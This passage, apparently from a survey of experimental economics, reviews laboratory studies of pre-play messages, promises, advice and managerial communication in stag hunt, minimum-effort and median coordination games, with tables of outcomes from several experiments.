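Clark and colleagues tested Aumann's argument with 160 people at the University of Manchester. Each person played either the 800/800 game or the 700/900 game for ten rounds, with a different partner each round. In half the sessions, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose ..." on a computer before acting. The average points in the table can be calculated from the shares of each outcome.

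| | 800/800 game | 700/900 game |
|---|---|---|
| Both took the risk, no messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both took the risk, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Players chose different actions, no messages | 30% | 27% |
| Players chose different actions, with messages | 13.5% | 47% |
| Times both announced the risky action | 148 | 130 |
| Times both then took it | 137 | 32 |
| Average points per round, no messages | 684 | 649 |
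| Average points per round, with messages | 886 | 638 |

People announced the risky action about as often in both games, 86% and 81% of the time, but only 45% of those who announced it in the 700/900 game went on to take it, against 87% in the 800/800 game. Messages made the efficient outcome more common in the 700/900 game, but they also led some people to take the risky action when their partner didn't, and average earnings fell slightly.

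Clark and colleagues ran only two sessions of 20 people in each condition, and people in a session influence one another through the partners they share. Still, the 1994 sessions and the 1996 repeats produced very similar results. The 700/900 game also requires players to have more confidence in their partner than the 800/800 game does, so Aumann's motive for lying is not the only difference between the games. But people behaved much the same in both games when they could not send messages.

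These results are hard to reconcile with Ellingsen and Östling's model, which implies that two players who have both announced the risky action will take it in either game, provided neither is at level 0. In the 700/900 game, both players did so after only a quarter of such announcements. But the model is meant for people playing a game for the first time, and these players had ten rounds to learn that promises were unreliable.

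Clark and colleagues ran two further sessions with the 900/700 game, in which senders have every reason to be honest. Messages were mostly truthful, but only about half of them announced the risky action, and most pairs settled on playing safe. When both players announced the risky action, they both took it 18 times out of 25. Clark and colleagues suggest that players had too little to gain from trying for 1,000 when the safe equilibrium gave them 900. They calculated from people's responses to messages that announcing the safe action was the better strategy, and would have remained so unless the safe equilibrium gave less than about 850.

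Charness reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Aumann's argument from experiments with 252 people in Barcelona. One player in each pair marked an intended action on a slip of paper, which the experimenter passed to the other. People played ten rounds, and the experimenter drew partners and the sender's role at random each round. In all three stag hunts, a sender who planned to play safe wanted the receiver to take the risk, so senders had the motive to lie that Aumann described. Yet pairs reached the efficient outcome 86% of the time with a message and 16% without one. Senders announced the risky action 95% of the time and kept their word in 94% of those cases.

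For a player who took the risk to break even, the other player had to take it too with a probability of at least 67%, 86% or 88%, depending on the game. With messages, the efficient share was nearly the same in all three games, so the higher threshold in the 700/900 game is less likely to explain the poor results in Manchester.

To test whether people simply dislike breaking a written promise, Charness had other participants send the same kind of message in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept only 12% of those promises, and receivers rarely trusted them. A dislike of lying might still matter when people have less to gain by lying. Breaking a promise that the other player believed earned 30 pesetas more than keeping it in the prisoner's dilemma, but 10 pesetas less in the stag hunts.

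Charness also tested Farrell's idea about the order of decisions. In this treatment, senders recorded their action before writing the message, and receivers knew the order. The payoffs were the same as in one of the three stag hunts, but the message read "I indicate that my play is ..." instead of "I intend to play ...". The efficient share was 38%, compared with 88% when senders wrote the message first and 13% without messages.

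Groups varied widely when senders had already acted. Charness had divided people into groups of six and drawn partners only from within a group. Two of the six groups took the risk almost every time, two soon played safe almost every time, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. If each group counts as one observation, the treatment differs significantly from the one where the message came first, but not from the one without messages. There were too few groups to rule out some benefit from the messages. The evidence that order matters is stronger and supports Farrell, since people trusted a message more when the sender had yet to act, although the change of wording may have contributed.

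### Why the two experiments disagree

Charness repeated his one-way procedure with the payoffs from Clark and colleagues' 700/900 game, and 84% of pairs reached the efficient outcome. So the payoffs alone cannot explain the difference between 86% in his own games and 18.5% in Manchester. He also tried the 800/800 payoffs and got 72%, close to the 65% in the first half of the 1992 experiment.

In these two repetitions, Aumann seems to have been right about what people who intend to play safe will say. Of the 23 senders who played safe in the 800/800 game, 20 honestly announced that they would. In the 700/900 game, where a lie could earn them more, all 13 who played safe announced the risky action. But so few people in Barcelona intended to play safe that receivers did well to believe the message anyway.

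In the repetition of the 700/900 game, 89% of senders who announced the risky action took it, just above the 87.5% that receivers needed to break even. If slightly more senders had lied, receivers would have done better to ignore the messages. Once receivers ignore them, senders have no reason to take the risk either, and their promises become even less reliable. Small differences in initial trust could therefore lead one session to the efficient outcome and another to one in which senders break their promises.

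*Communication and Efficiency in Coordination Game Experiments* (Burton, Loomes and Sefton, 2005) found that most players announced the risky action and took it if their partner had announced it too, but a significant minority misrepresented their intentions. In some sessions with such players, people settled into announcing the risky action and then taking the safe one.

It may also matter whether one or both players send messages. Clark and colleagues used two-way messages and Charness used one-way messages, and Charness suggests that a promise is harder to interpret when both players make one at the same time. Burton and colleagues compared the two directly in a stag hunt with somewhat different payoffs from those of 1992. According to Ellingsen and Östling, the efficient share was 52% with one-way messages and 34% with two-way messages, whereas in 1992 it was higher with two-way messages.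 How much two-way messages reassure players seems to depend on whether the promises are believable.

Charness's senders also wrote by hand while Clark and colleagues' players used computers, and students in Barcelona may have expected more honesty from one another than students in Manchester did. Nobody has varied all these features separately within one experiment. Dugar and Shahriar (2018), in *Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination*, found that bare statements of intention with fixed wording failed to improve efficiency in their stag hunts. When players could write anything they liked, most gave a reason for choosing the efficient action.

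### Words against past actions

If promises are sometimes unreliable, a player might learn more from what a new partner did last time. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared these two kinds of information at the University of Pittsburgh. In their stag hunt, the safe action always paid 55, and the risky action paid 70 if both players took it and 10 otherwise. Partners changed every round. From the second round on, one member of each pair either received a message about what the other intended to do or saw what the other had done in the previous round, depending on the treatment. Players in a control treatment received neither.

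| | No information | Message | Partner's last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players chose the same action | 51% | 84% | 67% |
| Both took the risk (approximate) | 36% | 75% | 59% |
| Message or last action matched the current choice | – | 89% | 80% |
| Took the risk after a risky message or action | – | 98% | 83% |
| Took the risk after a safe message or action | – | 13% | 56% |

Ellingsen and Östling cite the 84% as the share of efficient outcomes, but that figure also includes pairs in which both players chose the safe action. The approximate shares in the second row follow from Duffy and Feltovich's totals for individual choices and matching pairs.

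Messages worked better than past actions here, partly because people responded to them more sensibly. A player who took the risk needed the partner to take it at least 75% of the time to break even. Partners who had played safe in the previous round took the risk only 41% of the time, yet more than half of the people who saw that their partner had played safe took the risk anyway, losing about 20 points on average. Hardly anyone took the risk after the partner sent a message announcing the safe action.

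With only three sessions per treatment, Duffy and Feltovich could show that messages improved coordination over the control, but not that they worked better than observing past actions. The stag hunt also suited messages, because a player who intended to play safe earned 55 whatever the other player did and so gained nothing by lying. In the prisoner's dilemma, where a false promise to cooperate could increase the sender's earnings, only 63% of messages matched what the sender did, while past actions matched current ones 72% of the time.

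In a later experiment, reported in *Words, Deeds and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich showed receivers both the sender's message and the sender's previous action. Seeing both improved outcomes when the message and the action indicated the same choice, and worsened them when they conflicted.

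## Messages from every member of a larger group

Messages that reassure one partner may not be enough to coordinate a larger group. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) tested whether cheap talk still helps when all nine members of a group send a message.

The experiment had 252 students in 28 sessions of nine. Each group played eight rounds of either the minimum-effort game or the median game, with the same payoffs as the 1990 and 1991 experiments. In 16 of the sessions, each player began every round by sending a number from 1 to 7, which the instructions said they could use to indicate the action they planned to choose. Everyone then saw how many players had sent each number. After the round, players learned only their own payoff and the group's minimum or median, so they could not count how many people had chosen a different action from the one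 they sent.

| | Median game, no messages | Median game, messages | Minimum-effort game, no messages | Minimum-effort game, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Players choosing 7 in the first round | 29% | 54% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Sessions in which at least five of nine ended at 7 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Average earnings over eight rounds | $8.76 | $9.75 | $4.44 | $7.60 |
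| Average earnings in the poorest session | $7.49 | $7.49 | $4.23 | $3.90 |

In the median game, messages helped from the first round. Without them, the typical opening choice was 5, and groups tended to stay near their first median, as they had in 1991. With messages, the average choice rose over the early rounds, then held steady. The opening round matters a great deal in this game. If nine people choose independently, a majority choose 7 about 9% of the time when each has a 29% chance of choosing it, and about 60% of the time when each has a 54% chance.

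In the first round of the minimum-effort game, about 80% of players chose 7 with or without messages. This was far more than the 31% who did so in 1990, perhaps because the students were different. Even so, nine people who each choose 7 with a probability of 80% will all choose it only 13% of the time. In three of the four sessions without messages, one player chose 1 in the first round and the others soon lowered their choices. In the sessions with messages, the average choice fell only slightly and recovered a little in the last round.

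Messages therefore seem to have helped groups recover from a round that went wrong. Before anyone pays for another attempt, a new set of messages shows how many people still say they will choose 7, whereas full feedback shows who is still trying only after those people have paid.

The success rate of six in eight is somewhat generous. Blume and Ortmann count a session as successful if a majority ended at 7, which guarantees a median of 7 but not a minimum of 7. A session that ended with five players at 7 and four at 1 would count, though the five would earn ten cents each. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit work out from the earnings, in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, that only one of the eight groups kept its minimum at 7 throughout.

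Earnings are a better guide, and on average they rose by about $3. But if everyone had chosen 1 for eight rounds, each person would have earned $5.60, and two of the groups with messages averaged less than that. One of them averaged $3.90, less than any group without messages, and one of its members earned $2.00.

With only four silent sessions of the minimum-effort game, the difference in success rates is significant at the 10% level, compared with 5% for the median game. Blume and Ortmann ran so few because earlier experimenters had repeatedly found the same failure. They also ran the median game at Bowdoin College in Maine and the minimum-effort game at the University of Pittsburgh, so differences between the students could explain some of the contrast between the games.

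### Why one doubtful message matters more under the minimum

Most players chose the number they had announced. In the first round of the minimum-effort game, 86% of those who announced 7 chose it, and in the median game 81% did.

Suppose all nine players announce 7, and each keeps the promise with these probabilities. In the minimum-effort game, the chance that all eight of a player's colleagues choose 7 is about 30%. If those who break the promise choose 1, that chance would have to exceed 50% for choosing 7 to pay better than choosing 1. In the median game, a player who chooses 7 needs only four of the eight others to do the same for the median to be 7, which has a chance of about 99%. The same level of honesty therefore makes choosing 7 nearly safe in the median game but too risky in the minimum-effort game, at least for a single round. A group that stays together can make up for an early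 loss if later rounds go better.

Players also have more reason to exaggerate in the minimum-effort game. Someone who plans to choose 4 loses nothing if the others go higher, so they may as well announce 7. In the median game, a player with the same plan earns $1.05 if the median is 5 but only $0.85 if it is 7, and would rather announce 5. Blume and Ortmann conclude that messages are, in this sense, self-signalling in the median game but not in the minimum-effort game.

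In the two minimum-effort sessions that Blume and Ortmann count as failures, promises did lose their value. One group fell to the worst equilibrium, and in the other, eight of the nine players finished at 4 or 5. Many players in these sessions announced 7 and then chose less. Others announced 1 and chose it, which is harder to explain, because the announcement could only discourage everyone else. Blume and Ortmann suggest that these players did not want to mislead people who would lose money by believing them.

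If the chance of at least one broken promise rises with every added member, messages should help less as groups grow, but the evidence is thin. Agranov, in *Communication in Games*, compares results across studies and finds that messages help more in pairs than in larger groups. Among groups of more than two, however, the larger ones seem, if anything, to do better. Agranov knows of no experiment on these games that varies both group size and communication, and finds too little evidence to say which kinds of message work best in the minimum-effort game.

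### Mixed and changing messages

If all nine players announce 7, their messages are easy to interpret. But if five announce 7, two announce 5 and two announce 1, the group has not agreed on any equilibrium, and it is unclear what a player should believe. The arguments about credible promises between two players do not resolve this, because whether one player's announcement is believable depends on what the other eight announced.

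About half the players changed their message at least once. More than 30% did so between the first and second rounds, and about 15% between the last two. In the two failed minimum-effort sessions, the share changing their message stayed above 30% almost throughout.

Blume and Ortmann suggest two explanations for these changes. The first is that players were negotiating. Everyone prefers the same equilibrium, but some players aim for it while others try to make a lower outcome more certain. In the median game, the average choice was slightly higher than the average message in every round, which fits this explanation. Some players may have announced a middling number to secure a middling median, then chosen a higher one after seeing that others had announced higher numbers.

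The other reading comes from evolutionary theory, where a new message can work as a "secret handshake". If a group is stuck at a poor equilibrium, some players can start sending a message that nobody has been using and choose the efficient action only when others send it too. They gain when others send it and lose nothing when others don't.

The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Players in a failing group might also announce lower numbers simply because they now plan to choose them. Blume and Ortmann suggest asking players in advance how they would respond to each possible set of messages, which would be a more direct test.

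They also ask whether messages would still help a group that had already played several rounds without them. *Punishment Fosters Efficiency in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval, 2012) provides some discouraging evidence. Most of its groups first coordinated on an inefficient outcome, and letting members communicate for free after each round did not raise efficiency permanently. But members sent these messages after seeing one another's efforts, rather than just before the next choice, so either the timing or the history of failure could explain the result.

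Blume and Ortmann's players had to send a message every round and paid nothing for it. In *Coordination with decentralized costly communication*, Kriss, Blume and Weber (2016) consider this unrealistic for many organizations, where people can stay silent and speaking up takes time.

### Whether everyone must know that everyone heard

In Blume and Ortmann's experiment, all the players saw the same summary of messages. A group might do worse if its members got the same encouragement separately. Someone who reads "choose 7" may doubt that the others have read it, or that the others believe everyone has. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

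Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009), in *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, studied advice passed between "generations" of players. Eight people played ten rounds with the 1990 payoffs. Each then wrote advice, in their own words, for a successor in the next group of eight. Players earned their own payoff plus their successor's, so they had a reason to give good advice.

The advice reached the next generation in one of three ways. Under private advice, each player read only what their own predecessor had written. Under "almost common knowledge", everyone received the advice of all eight predecessors. Under common knowledge, the experimenter also read all of it aloud. Advice could bring groups to the efficient outcome only when the experimenter read it aloud.

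Players cannot learn from this kind of advice what others in their own group intend to do. It can only give them a shared idea of what to expect, which may be why it matters so much that they receive it together. Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra, in *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice*, found a similar pattern in a game where each player earns more by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. Groups did better when the experimenter read the advice aloud, and struggled when everyone received it without hearing it read.

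Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit replaced the advice with a recommendation from the experimenter. This had looked promising in an earlier experiment by John Van Huyck, Ann Gillette and Raymond Battalio, where 98% of pairs played the efficient equilibrium when an outside arbiter told them to. But in that game, the efficient equilibrium also required the least trust.

The new experiment used groups of five students in Auckland, who chose efforts from 1.1 to 1.7 in steps of 0.1. Each player earned, in New Zealand dollars, the group's lowest effort minus half of their own, which came to 85 cents if everyone chose 1.7 and 55 cents if everyone chose 1.1. After each round, players saw all five choices. After five ordinary rounds, each player received a sheet that told them to pick 1.7 in every round and explained what they would earn if everyone did. In some sessions, the experimenter also read the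 sheet aloud. The groups then played ten more rounds. The percentages below are shares of all the rounds groups played under each condition.

| | Fixed groups: minimum of 1.7 | Random groups: minimum of 1.7 | Random groups: minimum of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 1% | 0% | 46% |
| Recommendation on paper | 56% | 8% | 39% |
| Recommendation on paper and read aloud | 88% | 5% | 33% |
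| Bonus, on paper and read aloud | not tested | 66% (1.6 or 1.7) | 0% |

For groups that stayed together, reading the recommendation aloud almost eliminated failure. In the 12% or so of rounds that still failed, the minimum was 1.6. When people received the recommendation only on paper, the minimum was still 1.1 or 1.2 in 22% of rounds.

Reading a recommendation aloud also makes it harder to ignore, and players may have felt that the experimenter expected them to obey. The experiment cannot fully separate these effects from common knowledge. But if obedience were the main reason, reading aloud should also have helped when the experimenter reshuffled the groups every round, and it did not. In those reshuffled groups, effort jumped after either kind of recommendation and then declined, much as it did after the interruptions in Copenhagen.

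Randomly matched groups did much better with a bonus that paid each member an extra 50 cents whenever all five chose 1.7. The bonus changed people's expectations, and it also reduced how confident they had to be in the others for 1.7 to be the better choice. Without the bonus, choosing 1.7 over 1.1 pays only if there is at least a 50% chance that all four other members choose 1.7, which requires 84% confidence in each of them. The bonus lowers these figures to 27% and 72%.

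Even the bonus seems to have depended on a public announcement. In one session of 15 people, players read about the bonus on paper but did not hear it announced, and they did no better than players given a recommendation. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit then abandoned this treatment, so the evidence is slight. The other results for random matching are not much stronger, because each comes from two sessions of 20 people who were repeatedly matched with one another.

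They also paid players to predict the average choice in round 6, both before and after the message. In fixed groups, the share predicting an average of 1.7 rose from 17% to 63% with the paper alone and to 83% when the experimenter read it aloud. The difference between 63% and 83% is not statistically significant, although the groups went on to behave very differently. That is plausible because the lowest choice counts in this game, so a few pessimists can lower the outcome in several groups while hardly changing the average prediction.

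### Pledges towards an uncertain target

Members of a group may agree to contribute enough without knowing how much is needed. In a more recent experiment in Vienna, groups of ten students faced this problem. Each student had 20 tokens to contribute to a common fund. The first ten tokens a student contributed cost 10 cents each and the rest cost 50 cents each, while every token contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. Everyone lost €15 unless the lowest individual contribution reached a threshold.

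Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens. Others knew only that the computer would draw it from the whole numbers from 10 to 20, each equally likely. Each student first chose a contribution without communicating and did not learn the result. The experimenters then formed new groups, and each member pledged a contribution and proposed a total for the group. Everyone saw all the pledges and proposals before contributing again.

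| | Threshold known to be 15 | Threshold between 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of success, no communication | 30% | 2% |
| Average chance of success, with communication | 90% | 15% |
| Students who contributed exactly what they had pledged | 77% | 51% |

Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold and could communicate succeeded, even though they had only one attempt and were larger than Blume and Ortmann's groups. But the payoffs made it much easier to trust the others. Contributing 15 tokens instead of nothing cost a student €2.75, after their own return from the fund, and could save them €15. Contributing was therefore worthwhile even if there was only about an 18% chance that the other nine would give enough for the group to reach the threshold. Knowing the threshold also gave everyone the same obvious amount to pledge.

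When the threshold is unknown, groups again face the difficulty of the minimum-effort game, because every common contribution from 10 to 20 is an equilibrium. The most common pledge was 20, which would have guaranteed success if everyone had kept to it, but the most common contribution was 15. About 5% of students gave nothing. In 40% of the groups, at least one member gave fewer than 10 tokens, so the group was certain to fail. When the range was narrower, from 14 to 16, the average chance of success with communication was 46%.

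The silent decision always came first, so some of the improvement might have come from repeating the decision. But students got no feedback in between and had little to learn from, so communication is the more likely cause. Pledges and proposals came together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

Average contributions were about the same whether or not students knew the threshold, but groups failed because a few students gave very little. In other groups, success depended on whether the total contribution, rather than the lowest, reached a threshold ten times as high, so generous members could make up for the rest. With communication, these groups had a 60% chance of success when they knew the threshold and a 50% chance when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

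## A manager who speaks to a failing group

Members of a group that has settled on the lowest effort may all be willing to try again but not know when the others will, which a manager could tell them. Brandts and Cooper (2005) tested this in *It's What You Say Not What You Pay* by adding a fifth participant to the turnaround game, a manager whose pay depended on whether the four employees recovered.

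For the first ten rounds, the bonus rate was 6 and the manager could only watch. The manager then took over for twenty rounds, choosing a bonus rate from 6 to 15 in each round and earning, in experimental pesetas:

100 + (60 − 4 × bonus rate) × (lowest effort in the firm)

If all four employees choose an effort of 40, a manager who pays a bonus of 6 earns 1,540 and each employee earns 240. At a bonus of 10, the manager earns 900 and each employee earns 400. Everyone gains from high effort, but the manager wants to get it with a low bonus. Raising the bonus from 9 to 10 increases the manager's profit only if the minimum effort rises by more than a fifth. While the minimum effort is 0, raising the bonus costs the manager nothing.

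In one set of firms, the manager could only choose the bonus. In a second set, the manager could also write to all four employees before each round, in any words. In a third, the employees could also write back, but only to the manager, who saw their messages unsigned and in random order. In a fourth, a computer controlled the bonus, raising it to 10 in round 11 and leaving it there. Employees in all four sets had limited feedback.

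By round 10, the minimum was 0 in 77 of the 86 firms, and it averaged 2.4 across all firms. The table gives averages for later rounds.

| | Computer | Manager sets bonus only | Manager also writes | Manager and employees write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 10 | 28 | 27 | 21 |
| Bonus rate | 10 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| Minimum effort | 11.8 | 4.2 | 12.7 | 20.1 |
| Minimum effort, Cleveland | 12.1 | 5.1 | 15.4 | 28.0 |
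| Minimum effort, Barcelona | 11.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 16.9 |
| Manager's profit | 335 | 183 | 376 | 446 |
| Employee's pay | 245 | 197 | 231 | 286 |

The last figure for employees' pay is the average of the two cities' results. The paper gives 238, but this must be a misprint because it is lower than the result in either city.

Managers who could only set the bonus achieved very little. Their employees earned slightly less than the 200 pesetas they could have earned by always choosing 0. The computer seems to have done better, but mostly because its firms happened to have higher minimums in round 10. After adjusting for this, Brandts and Cooper found no significant difference between the computer and these managers.

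Messages from managers helped, and replies from employees helped more. The overall averages understate the benefit of replies, because most firms with one-way messages were in Cleveland, where firms did better, and most with two-way messages were in Barcelona. In a regression that adjusts for city and the minimum in round 10, the benefit of letting managers write is significant only at the 10% level, while the further benefit of letting employees reply is significant at the 1% level. In Barcelona, messages from the manager alone hardly raised the minimum.

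Replies helped even though employees could not use them to reassure one another. Employees gained from a recovery too, and some gave the manager useful advice. One manager had changed only the bonus until an employee wrote, "Send us some messages." The manager began writing, and the minimum rose. Another employee told a manager who had been making vague promises to say exactly what bonus would follow each level of effort. Managers who received replies also wrote more specific messages, asking for a particular effort level in 36% of rounds, compared with 14% when employees could not reply.

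### What successful managers wrote

To compare messages, Brandts, Cooper and two assistants each read the messages from ten firms and drew up a list of categories, then merged their lists. Two assistants who did not know the hypotheses independently marked which categories each message contained. Their markings agreed only moderately, with correlations around 0.6 for the main categories, so Brandts and Cooper averaged the two sets of markings.

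They then took the 39 firms that could communicate and had a minimum of 0 in round 10, and split them by how much the manager later earned. The table covers the manager's first five rounds in charge.

| | Managers at or below median profit | Managers above median profit |
|---|---|---|
| Average bonus rate | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Asked for more effort | 31% of rounds | 53% |
| Asked for a specific effort level | 9% | 34% |
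| Pointed out that higher effort pays | 13% | 23% |
| Offered a short-term deal, such as a higher bonus next round | 7% | 22% |
| Drew attention to the bonus | 1% | 26% |

The more successful and less successful managers paid almost the same bonus but wrote very different messages. However, managers chose what to write, so the messages may be correlated with recovery without having caused it. For example, the less successful managers complained more often over all twenty rounds, but the more successful managers complained more in the first five. Managers probably complained because their firms were failing, rather than causing the failure by complaining.

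To reduce this problem, Brandts and Cooper adjusted for the firm's minimum in the previous two rounds. They estimated that asking for more effort went with 33% more profit in the same round, drawing attention to the bonus with 34% more, and pointing out the benefits of effort with 19% more. Pointing out the benefits seemed to matter mainly the first time a manager did it. The adjustment cannot rule out every other explanation. For instance, a manager who writes clearly may also be better at choosing when to raise the bonus. Experimenters could test the effect of the messages more firmly by assigning them at random.

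Drawing attention to the bonus is a surprising entry on this list, because employees could already see the bonus on their screens. Managers usually mentioned it to suggest that the pay was good or was a reward for past effort. After one firm's minimum rose from 20 to 30, its manager thanked the employees and announced that the bonus would rise to 11. The firm eventually reached a minimum of 40 with a bonus of 12. The message may have encouraged more effort, but the manager was also responding to effort that had already improved.

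Brandts and Cooper found that long-term plans were associated with higher effort in firms whose minimum effort had just been 0, but with slightly lower effort across all firms. In failing firms, managers often proposed to raise the bonus step by step as effort rose. Once a firm was doing well, they more often used a plan to claim a larger share of the earnings, for example by alternating between a high and a low bonus, and employees tended to resent this.

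### The bonus as a signal

An increase in the bonus was associated with a higher minimum in the same round, but the level of the bonus made no significant difference. This fits the earlier turnaround experiments, where an increase of any size seemed to work mainly as a shared cue to try again.

If so, the higher bonus may not need to last. Brandts describes an experiment on firms with full feedback, in which the experimenters raised the bonus from 6 to 14 for ten rounds and then cut it. After a cut to 10, the average minimum rose. After a cut to 6, it fell sharply, though not to its original level. Of the 19 firms that had a cut, ten ended with the same minimum as before the cut.

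Whether employees kept up their effort after the cut to 6 depended on how they reacted to one another. Eight of the ten firms had a minimum effort above 0 at the time of the cut. In two of these, nobody changed their effort. In the other six, at least one employee immediately dropped below the old minimum. Four of these six declined because other employees then cut their effort too, and two recovered because the others held steady.

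Brandts and Cooper conclude that managers' messages matter more than the bonuses they pay. They estimate that raising the bonus by one point was associated with 7% less profit on average, because the extra pay cost more than the extra effort brought in. After a round in which the minimum effort was 0, the same increase was associated with 6% more profit, still far less than the gain associated with the most effective messages.

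But managers who could write also paid an average bonus of more than 9. An employee who raises their effort breaks even, on average, if the chance that all three others follow is 5 divided by the bonus rate, which is 83% at a bonus of 6 and 56% at a bonus of 9. No treatment combined messages with a bonus fixed at 6, so the experiment cannot show whether messages would have been enough without the higher bonus.

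### Leaders without a bonus

Dong and colleagues kept the bonus at 6 and studied 252 students in Nottingham, in fixed groups of four. In each group, one randomly chosen member became the leader for ten rounds. In some groups, the leader suggested an effort level and then everyone chose at the same time. In others, the leader chose first and the rest saw that choice before making their own.

Thirty groups got a leader after ten rounds without one, while five control groups never had a leader. By round 10, the minimum was 0 in 32 of these 35 groups, including 27 of the 30 about to get a leader. When the leaders took over, 48 of the 108 people in those 27 groups immediately raised their effort, and average effort in round 11 was 14. Effort jumped less in the control groups, so the increase was probably more than the usual response to an interruption. But the increase didn't last, and by round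 20 the minimum was 0 again in all 27 groups, whichever kind of leader they had.

Another 28 groups had a leader from the start. In round 10, nine of them had a minimum above 0, compared with three of the 35 groups without a leader, so leadership helped somewhat before a group had failed. Ten rounds after the experimenters removed the leaders, only five groups still had a minimum above 0. Across the whole experiment, people in groups that had a leader at some point earned an average of 191 points a round, and those in the control groups earned 183. The difference was not significant, and everyone could have earned 200 by choosing 0.

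Many followers had decided in advance to ignore the leader. In the failed groups whose leaders made suggestions, about 30% of followers said in round 11 that they would choose 0 even if the leader suggested 40. By round 20, about 75% said this.

Suppose each of three followers has a 70% chance of going along with the leader. The chance that all three do so is 34%, but the leader needs 83% to break even. A bonus of 14 would lower the break-even chance to 36%, still above 34%. A higher bonus would therefore have had to persuade some reluctant followers to try, as well as improve the odds for those already willing.

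Leaders were also partly to blame. When they suggested an effort above 0, they chose less than they had suggested about 44% of the time. In 22 of the 58 groups with a leader, the leader could have raised the minimum in the first round of leadership by choosing a higher effort. On average, though, no effort above 0 would have earned leaders more than 200.

The two experiments had the same number of people choosing effort, so group size cannot explain why only one found large benefits. But they differed in several ways.

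| After the group had failed | Brandts and Cooper | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing effort | 4 | 4 |
| Leader | A separate manager who chose no effort | One of the four |
| Bonus rate | 6 to 15, averaging 9 to 10 | 6 |
| Message | Free text | A single number, or the leader's own choice |
| Feedback | Minimum only | Everyone's effort |
| Rounds with a leader | 20 | 10 |

The feedback favoured the Nottingham groups, which makes their failure more striking. The low bonus is an obvious possible explanation, but the limited message may also have contributed. A leader who can send only a number cannot explain why high effort pays, make promises or respond to doubts. Brandts and Cooper's manager also did not choose an effort, and so could not promise one effort and then choose another.

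Jordi Brandts, David Cooper and Roberto Weber published an experiment in 2015 that suggests the kind of message matters. It used the same payoffs as the Nottingham experiment, and Dong and colleagues report that free-form messages from a leader raised effort. Some groups elected their leaders, who did better than leaders chosen at random. Voting for a leader gives members some reason to expect the others to listen, which is the reassurance they need. But an election may also pick better leaders, so the result need not come from the leader's legitimacy alone.

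### Employees who disagree and know more than the manager

In the minimum-effort game, everybody prefers the same outcome, and a manager who could dictate effort could easily achieve it. In *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, Brandts and Cooper (2025) studied a case where even a manager with full control can make the wrong choice.

Two employees each end up with an option from 1 to 5. In every round, the computer draws one of the five as the best option for the firm, and only the employees learn which it is. Each employee starts with 54 points and loses:

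- 14 for each step between the two employees' options
- 7 for each step between their own option and their favourite, which is 5 for the first employee and 1 for the second
- 4 for each step between their own option and the firm's best option

The manager earns the sum of what the employees earn. If both employees use the firm's best option, that sum is always 80. But if the best option is 1, the first employee gets only 26 points and the second gets 54. If both instead use option 3, the safe action, they earn 32 each. When both use option 3, they always earn the same amount.

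When the employees choose for themselves, any shared option is an equilibrium, but they rank the five equilibria in opposite orders. They fail to coordinate when they choose different options and so reach no equilibrium.

A manager who chooses for both employees can prevent this, but has to ask them which option is best, and they have a reason to lie. An employee gains 7 points and loses at most 4 when the shared option moves one step towards their favourite. So the first employee wants the manager to believe the best option is 5, and the second wants the manager to believe it is 1. In theory, the manager should ignore them both and choose 3.

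Brandts and Cooper tested seven arrangements with students in Valencia, using 27 fixed groups for each. The results below come from the last nine of 18 rounds. In the final column, 0% means a group earned what it would have earned by always using option 3, and 100% means it always used the best option.

| Who chose the options | Communication | Both used the same option | Share of possible gain over option 3 |
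|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | None | 69.5% | −108% |
| Employees | Fixed messages between employees | 77.8% | −58% |
| Employees | Fixed-format advice from manager | 69.5% | −77% |
| Employees | Chat between employees | 97.5% | 14% |
| Employees | Chat including manager | 90.9% | 3% |
| Manager | Employees each report a number | 99.6% | 7% |
| Manager | Chat including manager | 100% | 44% |

Advice in a fixed format did not help here. In 15% of their messages, managers did not recommend that the employees use the same option. Even when managers did recommend it, the employees followed this advice only 65% of the time. Employees who could chat with each other nearly always coordinated, but often on option 3.

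When managers chose the options and employees could report only a number, 58% of the reports were true, far more than theory predicts. Managers wasted much of this information. When both employees reported the same number, it was correct 98% of the time, but managers chose a different one in 18% of those cases. A manager who followed matching reports and otherwise chose 3 would have achieved 24% of the possible gain over the whole experiment. The actual managers did slightly worse than they would have by always choosing 3.

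Only the combination of chat and managerial control did significantly better than always using option 3. It did not do significantly better than letting employees choose after chatting with the manager, because results under that arrangement varied so much. Four groups earned the maximum under each arrangement, but in five of the nine worst groups with chat, the manager could only advise. Many of those managers said very little.

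Managers with full control did better with chat because employees rarely lied about the best option, doing so in only 3.4% of conversations. Brandts and Cooper tested whether employees were honest because the manager could ask for the truth or because a colleague could expose a lie, using a further treatment with fixed messages that imitated such features of chat. Lying fell by less than half as much as it had with real chat, and the groups earned no more than before. Why people lie so much less in free conversation remains unexplained.

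## Messages that cost money or bind the sender

Free messages often fail because players suspect that some senders will break their word. To make messages more believable, experimenters have made them harder to go back on, or charged for them so that only people who expect a good outcome have a reason to send one.

### Becoming committed little by little

Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, had players announce efforts before a minimum-effort game and gradually become committed to them. Their procedure is a form of what Kamada and Kandori (2020), in *Revision Games*, call a revision game:

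1. Each player prepares an initial effort.
2. A countdown runs towards a deadline that everyone knows.
3. During the countdown, each player gets chances at random moments to change the prepared effort, and players can see what the others have prepared.
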